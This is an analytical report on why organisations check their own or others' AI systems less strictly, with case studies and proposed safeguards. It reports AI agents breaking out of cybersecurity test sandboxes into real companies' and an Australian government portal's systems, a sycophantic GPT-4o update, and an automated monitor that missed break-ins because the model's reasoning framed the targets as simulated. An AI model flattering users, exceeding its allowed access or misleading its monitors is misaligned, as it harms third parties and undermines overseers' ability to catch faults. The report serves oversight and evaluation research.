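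### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's own staff warned its managers before the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI was unusually frank about what it had tested in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

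The new version did well on the standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced model designers talk to each new model before its release, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery itself. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its required pre-release tests measured it. It released the new version because of the good evaluation and trial results, despite the designers' vague unease.

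The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Afterwards it called the release "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch, even when those concerns are hard to measure.

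The people closest to the model were the first to sense that something was wrong, which fits the finding that experts are strict with work they understand. The lapse came later, when managers decided how much weight to give their concerns. Escalation of commitment could have played a part, since the company had already put work into the update. But a buyer might well have accepted a vendor's update with the same excellent scores, happy trial users and a few uneasy testers. The way the company ranked evidence explains the decision about as well as any attachment to its own product.

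### Models that broke out of their tests

In 2026, several AI companies learned that their models had broken into real organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. iTnews reports in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI noticed the break-in only well after the threat was over and someone had alerted the FBI.

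The news led Anthropic to check its own records. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reading old test transcripts on July 23 and found three break-ins by the next day, the earliest from April. It told the affected organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30. The two organizations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. The evidence of the April break-in was already in Anthropic's logs and the search took about a day, so the company could have found the break-in months earlier if someone had thought to look.

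Even that search missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in test runs it had overlooked, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR. The company reported the break-in in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after widening its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to read, and Anthropic found no further cases as serious as the four.

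The builders in these incidents were also customers. A specialist company called Irregular had made the test environments in which the Claude models ran. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In August, Meta confirmed a similar break-in by one of its models and attributed it to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026). In OpenAI's Hugging Face case, by contrast, an agent found its own way out through an unknown software flaw (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

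The companies may have failed to check whether the supplier's test environment was connected to the internet because they trusted a specialist, or because each side thought the other had checked, which is also how responsibility gets lost between builders and adapters. Both are better explanations than pride in their own models. Anthropic acknowledged failures on both sides and said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, whereas Meta's statement attributed the mistake to the supplier, Irregular.

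In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a problem with its models' alignment, because Claude had believed that its targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that the targets were real. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Anthropic's milder first explanation could reflect leniency toward its own product. The company attributes it to wanting to disclose quickly, and it published the harsher conclusion itself about six weeks later.

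The follow-up also tested whether automated monitoring would have caught the break-ins. One monitor, which used Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the most serious case, because Claude's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Reading the author's justification along with the work can apparently lead a reviewer to drop an objection. It is unknown whether the reasoning would have had less effect on a monitor built on another company's model.

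### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

Noticing a fault and telling the people it affects are separate steps, and the June 2026 breach of an Australian government website involved both. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and messages tabled in parliament.

On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved some non-public data. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of a public product. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing "billions" of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on September 10, using an address meant for tips from the public, and staff first saw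 the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this was far too slow, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). His government has since announced plans for an AI regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

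The time spent searching billions of records is easier to excuse than the month OpenAI took to send an email after documenting the breach. Beliefs about who made the models can't explain that month either. Anthropic, which was also dealing with break-ins by its own models, contacted the first three victims within three days of finding the evidence. Both companies knew the models were theirs, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps procedures, legal advice, or the number of incidents OpenAI had found in its review.

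### Who noticed, and how fast

The table puts the cases side by side. The last column gives explanations that would hold whoever had made the system.

| Case | Role of the organization | Who noticed first | How long it took | Other explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epic sepsis model at Michigan | Buyer | Nurses, then the hospital's researchers | Alerts paused in 2020, test published in 2021, after a 2018 release | Sparse documentation, disputed definition of sepsis |
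| Epic mortality index at Stanford | Buyer | Oncologists using it | Unknown | Index designed for all adults |
| Bing chatbot | Adapter | Users and journalists | Days | Race with Google |
| GPT-4o update | Builder | The company's own expert testers | Before release, but two days to confirm | Good test scores, no test for flattery |
| Hugging Face break-in | Builder | People outside OpenAI | About a week, by sources' accounts | Weak monitoring of test runs |
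| Claude break-ins | Builder, and buyer of the test environment | Anthropic, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Three to seven months | Confusion over who had checked the environment |
| Medicare portal | Builder | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Up to 54 days | Huge number of records to search |

How long it took to notice a fault depended more on how visible it was than on who had made the system. Millions of people saw GPT-4o's flattery at once. Nobody was reading the logs of the Claude tests, and a missed case of sepsis looks like any other missed case unless someone compares thousands of records. No builder and buyer in these cases faced similar faults, so the times can't show which of them notices faults sooner.

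### What incident records leave out

Hospitals that never test a vendor's model have nothing to report. Both hospital systems in the table are academic centers whose researchers publish, so the best-documented lapses by buyers come from unusually careful ones. A count of incidents would make Michigan look worse than a hospital that used the same model for years without checking it.

The records also lack a count of the systems that worked. Anthropic is a partial exception because it said how many test runs it had searched. The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But the 141,006 were runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet, so the risk in runs where it actually could was presumably higher. For Bing and the sepsis model, there is no comparable count of similar products that caused no trouble.

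Companies decide for themselves how much to reveal. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). Meta's first statement about its break-in was "very brief", Huo said on NPR in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026), though Fortune (2026) reported that the company promised a full retrospective. A letter to Meta published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) calls for federal rules on testing and disclosure, which the United States did not have for such tests. Without these rules, a company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes the results can have a longer list of failures than one that never looks.

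Several incidents can also share one cause. Anthropic, Meta and Google all had break-ins in tests that Irregular had set up. A count by company would show three builders that failed to contain their models, but the cause might be one supplier whose work none of the three had checked. In that case, the incidents are much weaker evidence about builders in general.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI's testers were right to be uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI has not published how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about half of all good updates, OpenAI was not obviously careless to ignore them this time. Anthropic made a similar choice with Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious break-in. It trained two versions and picked the one employees found more usable, even though it did slightly worse on alignment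 tests. The difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls the choice a mistake, but many people would have taken the difference for noise at the time.

Motives are even harder to determine, because organizations write their own explanations. OpenAI's first post about the flattering update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, did not mention the uneasy testers. A researcher who relied on it would have concluded that nobody at the company had noticed a problem, and might have blamed the company's blind faith in its own model. The fuller account published days later did mention the testers, and it supports a different explanation.

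Public databases have these problems too, and some of their own. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and sorts news reports of AI incidents, and it has two entries for the break-in by Meta's model. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the event as harm to property. Anyone counting entries would count the break-in twice and find conflicting answers about whether it caused harm.

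The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, names the alleged developer and deployer of each system, but a tally of these fields can't show whether builders or buyers let more faults through until someone rereads the entries and records who was actually using each system. Such a tally would count an incident as a builder's when the developer and deployer match, and as an adapter's or a buyer's when they differ. This rule would misclassify entry 1228, which concerns a data breach at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, involving applicants to a housing program and the use of ChatGPT. The agency responded by restricting its staff's use of unauthorized AI tools. The entry lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer, and the state government only among those harmed, although the checks that failed were those of the agency, which was using OpenAI's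 product.

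## Measures against authorship bias, and how well they have been tested

Which measure would help depends on why an organization failed to check a system properly, and incident reports rarely show the reason. Hiding a vendor's name won't help a hospital that can't export the model's scores. Similarly, a team that is sure its own model is fine won't check it harder because it has better access. The table sorts the main measures by the cause they address. No known trial has tested whether any of them makes an organization check a whole AI system equally hard regardless of who made it.

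| Cause | Measure | Closest test so far | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | Hide the author from human reviewers | Field experiment on code review at Google | Harder to consult the author |
| Belief | Let an AI reviewer judge its work in a new conversation | Experiments with ten models | More computing |
| Belief | Have staff consider the outsider's point of view | Survey of 565 projects | Staff time |
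| Knowledge | Collect other organizations' experience with a product | One case study | May take the place of testing |
| Incentive | Separate the checkers from the makers | None | Skilled staff who know the model less well |
| Access | Let outsiders work inside the AI company | Early pilots without a comparison group | Risk to secrets, and dependence on the company |
| Access | Write testing rights into contracts | None | Negotiation, perhaps a higher price |
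| Belief and incentive | Apply the same test rules to every source | None | Ignores useful facts about the maker |

### Hiding the author

Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, describe the best test of anonymous review in real work. In early 2019 they built a browser extension that hid the author's username in Google's code review tool and related emails. They randomly assigned 439 volunteers either to use it or to review code as usual. Of these, 300 engineers reported on 5,217 anonymous reviews, and 95 reported on 1,935 ordinary reviews. After approving each change, the engineers using the extension guessed who had written it.

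Most code at Google goes to a reviewer on the author's own team, and in normal reviews, reviewers guessed the author correctly 77% of the time, were unsure 21% of the time and were wrong 2% of the time. Google also has "readability" reviews, which check whether code follows the company's practices for a particular programming language. The company picks these reviewers at random from a queue that can contain hundreds of people, and they guessed correctly only 5% of the time.

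Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared code reviews with and without the author's name, and speed and quality seemed about the same. They measured speed by how long a reviewer actively worked on a change, and quality by whether anyone had to undo the change in the next ten months. Hiding the name made reviewers think less about who outranked whom, but it also made it harder to talk problems through with the author. The researchers therefore recommend showing the author's time zone, letting reviewers uncover the name when they need it, and revealing it to everyone right after the review.

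The experiment did not measure whether anonymity reduced bias, which the researchers thought would probably take a larger study. A rough calculation suggests how much larger. In the Microsoft experiment, a junior title lowered competence ratings by about 0.18 standard deviations. If hiding names removes such an effect only when the reviewer can't identify the author, the average reduction in normal reviews would be

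0.18 × (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.04 standard deviations.

By the 16/*d*² rule of thumb, detecting this would take more than 9,000 reviews per group, even if a different engineer did each one.

Anonymity should therefore work best where testers and developers don't know each other. A central team that tests models for 50 hospitals is more like Google's readability reviewers in this respect than like a group of close colleagues. Some systems also make it easier to hide who built them. A chatbot may name its maker when asked, and a vendor's software usually displays a logo, but someone testing a risk model needs only a file of its scores.

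Hiding the maker's identity might also make testing stricter in general, since Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite research suggesting that reviewers of academic papers are more critical when they don't know who the authors are. But testers would lose useful facts, such as a vendor's history of bad updates. A coordinator who knows the maker could give testers those facts and pass their questions to the maker without revealing who it is.

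### A new conversation for AI reviewers

Moving the work into a new conversation is the best-tested measure in the table, and it nearly removes self-attribution bias in AI reviewers. Khullar and colleagues call the problem relatively easy to avoid. In one of their tests, a model had written insecure code because of malicious instructions hidden in a code base. The reviewing model was five times as likely to approve that code when the conversation presented it as its own work. Giving models more room to reason before answering did not reliably help.

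Reviewing work in a new conversation takes more computing, because the model has to process the text again instead of reusing the calculations it stored the first time. This hardly matters for a short patch, but it could for an agent that has worked for hours and left a book-length transcript.

With long transcripts, it is also unclear what to copy into the new conversation. The reviewer needs enough context to judge the work, but the author's reasoning can mislead it, as it did the monitor in Anthropic's break-ins. Khullar and colleagues used short tasks, so their results don't show how much to include.

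An organization can't clear a human engineer's memory of having built a model, so the nearest equivalent is to have someone else check the model.

### Separating checkers from makers in banks

American bank supervisors put this idea into written guidance in 2011. The Federal Reserve issued its version as a letter called SR 11-7. The supervisors asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. Those validating a model generally should not have developed or used it, and should have no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the validation work if someone independent reviewed it. Banks were asked to apply the same principles to vendors' models, while allowing for details that vendors keep secret.

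On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the earlier guidance with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and its three conditions. It still calls for the bank or an outside party to validate vendors' models, and for continued monitoring afterwards. Under the guidance, a bank that customizes a vendor's model should also document, justify and evaluate its changes.

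But the new guidance also states that validation quality depends on rigor and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure". It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

There is a good case for putting rigor before organizational structure. A separate validation department can produce long reports with little criticism, especially if its staff have never built a model. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers were stricter with work close to their own expertise, and the unease about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update came from the designers who knew its models well. The agencies also wanted to fit the guidance to each bank's size and risks, as the OCC, which supervises national banks, explained when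 it announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Even the 2011 letter told banks to judge independence by what validators did and achieved, so the change is partly one of emphasis.

Rigor is much harder for a supervisor to check than structure. An organization chart shows whether validators report to the head of model development, but the supervisor has to read the validation itself to judge its quality. The bank's staff may misjudge it too, since people often miss the flaws in their own reasoning, as Trouche and colleagues found. If the bank merged its developers and validators, staff could sincerely believe that reviews were as tough as before. The new guidance offers some protection, because it still calls for "sufficient independence" and warns about conflicting incentives between development and validation groups.

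The objection seems strongest for models a bank builds itself. With a vendor's model, nobody at the bank wrote the code, and expert reviewers are probably harder to find than independent ones. Even then, the manager who chose the vendor shouldn't decide whether its model passes.

Excluding generative AI is harder to defend. The agencies say they excluded it because it is new and changing fast, and some of the guidance does fit it poorly. A bank can compare predicted loan defaults with actual ones, but a chatbot's answers often have no single outcome to compare them with. Yet banks depend on other companies' models most when they use generative AI. The guidance leaves banks to choose suitable controls for it under their existing practices. The OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

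No known study compares how many faults banks find with and without separate validators. Researchers might be able to run a partial test by comparing how validation changes after April 2026 at banks just above and just below the $30 billion threshold, since these banks should otherwise be similar. A difference would show that the guidance as a whole affects banks, but not whether separate validators find more faults.

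### Outsiders at desks inside AI companies

Because a bank's validators still work for the bank, regulators also station their own examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic has compared its newest arrangement to this practice. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the company has given six METR staff members laptops, office space and internal tools close to those of its own risk teams. It encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the aim is to narrow the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. It also sets conditions for independence, such as requiring that evaluators hold no equity in the company.

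The main argument for embedding external evaluators in a company is that they can test models during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during development, so testing only finished models could not have caught the problem. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an outsider can't test those through a public interface.

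OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its agreement. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic and with the older ones in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

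| | Outside testers at OpenAI, 2025 | Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Early versions of models, selected test results and, for some testers, the model's reasoning | For six weeks, a handful of models with their reasoning, plus selected tests and many past transcripts | Internal tools roughly like those of the company's risk teams |
| What the company can remove | Anything confidential, including results from unreleased models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Only narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture |
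| Publication | Only with OpenAI's written approval | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models | No veto |
| Right to discuss the limits | The contract terms were themselves confidential | Can report refused requests and whether cuts affected its conclusions | Can say whether it thinks a cut was justified |

OpenAI's new terms are clearly better for outsiders than its old ones, but narrower than Anthropic's terms for METR. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can refuse requests for more access. But Transluce accepts no payment, and its uncut findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR's rights are an exception at Anthropic, whose other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

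Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that OpenAI's program falls short of this promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

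Outsiders may learn most about leniency from casual conversation. An assessor who saw only test scores would probably have approved the GPT-4o update, despite the designers' unease.

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research gave an early sign of what access can reveal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

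The two sides disagreed about wording rather than a hidden fault, and Anthropic's version was defensible, but an outsider with only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was. Readers are still in a similar position. Brinsa complains that they got METR's verdict without most of the evidence.

If psychological ownership grows with familiarity, outsiders who spend months inside a company may also come to feel that its models are partly theirs. Rotating these outsiders would help but would lose what they have learned. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts, which address loyalty to an employer more than attachment to a model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as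 access.

One inexpensive safeguard is to publish a review both before and after the company responds to it. METR did this with its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research and listed the differences between the versions. Readers can then judge whether the reviewer corrected mistakes or gave in to the company. A company could test whether embedding reviewers works by planting known faults in a model and its logs, then comparing how many an embedded team and an ordinary outside team find, though no company is known to have tried this.

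### A fair hearing for outside work

Independent checkers guard mostly against leniency toward an organization's own work. Not-invented-here bias, a negative attitude toward outside knowledge, calls for different measures. Hannen and colleagues divide these into direct measures, which try to change the attitude, and indirect measures, which weaken its effect on decisions without changing it. In 32 interviews and three focus groups, they found that companies mostly use direct measures.

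A survey of 565 projects studied one indirect measure, perspective taking. For example, an engineer might imagine how a technology looks to the people who developed it and what problem they were trying to solve. The results supported its effectiveness. But nobody assigned projects at random to use it, and teams that try to understand outsiders may also be better managed or have better partners.

The Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica tried to supply missing information instead. It had a portfolio of about 400 start-ups, but few of its business units would work with them. Managers feared that a start-up would fail within months, or said they had already committed to something similar. Telefónica began referring neglected start-ups to other telecommunications companies, tracking what happened there, and reporting the results to its own units. Chesbrough and Bez (2026) studied this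 routine in *How to Make Open Innovation Work Better?*, using 27 interviews from between 2019 and 2025.

Staff at first hoped that a rival's success would embarrass managers into changing their minds. This worked mainly on managers who had never dealt with a start-up, while experienced ones cared whether the product suited them. Evidence that a product worked elsewhere was more persuasive. One unit hesitated for 18 months over a Spanish AI company, then signed a contract with it after Vodafone did. Units have since begun asking for news of start-ups without being prompted.

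The study has no comparison group. A start-up with a large Vodafone contract is a safer partner than one without, so some managers may have been cautious rather than biased. Chesbrough and Bez themselves reinterpret not-invented-here bias as largely a lack of information. If so, the routine addresses missing knowledge more than a dislike of outsiders.

Both studies also count using outside technology as success, but use doesn't show that the technology was tested well. One Telefónica manager said that if a start-up's product failed, it would help that Orange and Deutsche Telekom had chosen it too. Their choice would protect the manager's reputation but wouldn't help find the fault. If each hospital bought a risk model because its neighbors had, dozens of purchases could rest on a single test. Sharing test reports, including failures, would improve safety more than sharing lists of customers.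 Telefónica and its partners share only whether a project succeeded overall, partly because of competition law.

### The same rules for every source

An organization can also adopt rules that apply regardless of who built a system, without trying to change people's beliefs. The simplest such rule bases the depth of testing on the harm a system could do. The new American bank guidance does roughly this by tying rigor to a model's "materiality", which combines how much of the business depends on the model with what the bank uses it for. A model that approves most of a bank's loans should get the same depth of review whether an employee or a vendor wrote it.

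This approach ignores real differences between makers, but the added cost may be small. Suppose, in the earlier stopping model, that a missed fault loses $1,000,000, an hour of testing costs $200 and *k* = 0.05. Suppose also that the vendor's system has a 30% chance of a serious fault and the in-house system has a 10% chance. A hospital that knew these chances would test the vendor's system for 86 hours and its own for 64. If it instead assumed 20% for both, it would test each for 78 hours. This would cost it about $770 more than ideal testing on its own system and $380 more on the vendor's. The badly overconfident team in the earlier example lost about $27,000. With these invented numbers, a hospital that can't be sure its staff are free of favoritism should prefer the crude rule of equal testing.

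The rule can also consider a maker's record without relying on feelings about the maker. A hospital could require extra testing of any system whose last two updates caused serious errors, including any built by its own data team.

Fixing the pass mark before anyone sees the results protects against leniency at a later stage, when people explain away a bad score. A written plan should also specify which results to double-check. Such a plan could have required Anthropic to recheck all of its staff's survey answers, or a random sample, instead of only the worrying ones. A fixed mark may prove badly chosen, so the organization needs a way to change it that doesn't depend on which system has just failed.

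These measures help only buyers who can run the test. A contract can give the buyer the right to export the system's scores, try the system on past cases, see how the vendor defined and measured accuracy, hear about updates in advance, and share test results with other customers. The EU's AI Act will require some of this cooperation for high-risk systems, but only in certain cases. A large hospital chain can probably negotiate these terms more easily than a rural hospital, which may have to join a purchasing group.

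No known trial has compared organizations that use these rules with organizations that don't. The reasons for adopting them are the biases they are meant to block and the little effort it takes to write them down.

### One hospital, two models

Suppose a hospital has two models that warn nurses when a patient is about to deteriorate. Its data team built one and a vendor supplied the other. The models will run on separate wards with the same number of patients, and a missed warning would do equal harm on either ward, so both models must pass the same checklist. The hospital appoints a checker who neither built the first model nor chose the second.

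| Check | Requirement for both models | Needed from the data team | Needed from the vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | The hospital defines deterioration before the test | The definition used in training | The definition behind its advertised accuracy |
| Patients | The same 4,000 recent stays, which neither model saw in training | A list of the records used in training | Confirmation that it did not train on these records |
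| Accuracy | At a fixed number of alerts, the model almost certainly catches more than 60% of patients who deteriorate | A file of scores | The right to export scores |
| Groups of patients | No large group does much worse, by a margin set in advance | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Monitoring | Staff notice a planted fault, such as a changed laboratory unit, within a day | A test copy of the model | A test copy of the model |
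| Updates | The model repeats the accuracy test after every change | Notice of changes | Notice of changes, written into the contract |

If the vendor refuses to supply something on the list, its model fails that check. Otherwise a secretive vendor would get an easier test than an open one. The data team can't skip items either, even if everyone at the hospital knows and trusts it.

For the accuracy test, a colleague converts both sets of scores to rankings and labels the files A and B at random. The checker can then count the hits without knowing which model produced them. Each model flags its 600 highest-ranked stays. Among the 4,000 stays, 200 patients deteriorated. Model A catches 128 of them (64%) and model B catches 142 (71%). The plan says that a model passes if the lower end of its 95% range is above 60%:

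Model A: 0.64 − 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36/200) ≈ 0.57, so it fails.

Model B: 0.71 − 1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29/200) ≈ 0.65, so it passes.

The colleague then reveals that the data team built model A. The team objects that 64% is above 60%, and that more patients would have narrowed the range. The second point is fair, because with about 550 deteriorating patients, the low end of the range for a model that caught 64% would just reach 60%. But the hospital should grant a larger test only if the plan allowed one for any model that came this close. If the plan has no such rule, the hospital can add one for the future and apply it to both models.

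The checker should also record the hours spent on each item. Even if every model gets the same checklist, a checker who knows who made each one by the monitoring stage might spend a week trying to break the vendor's model and an afternoon on the hospital's own. A few years of these records would show, model by model, whether this happens, which no hospital survey has yet been able to do.
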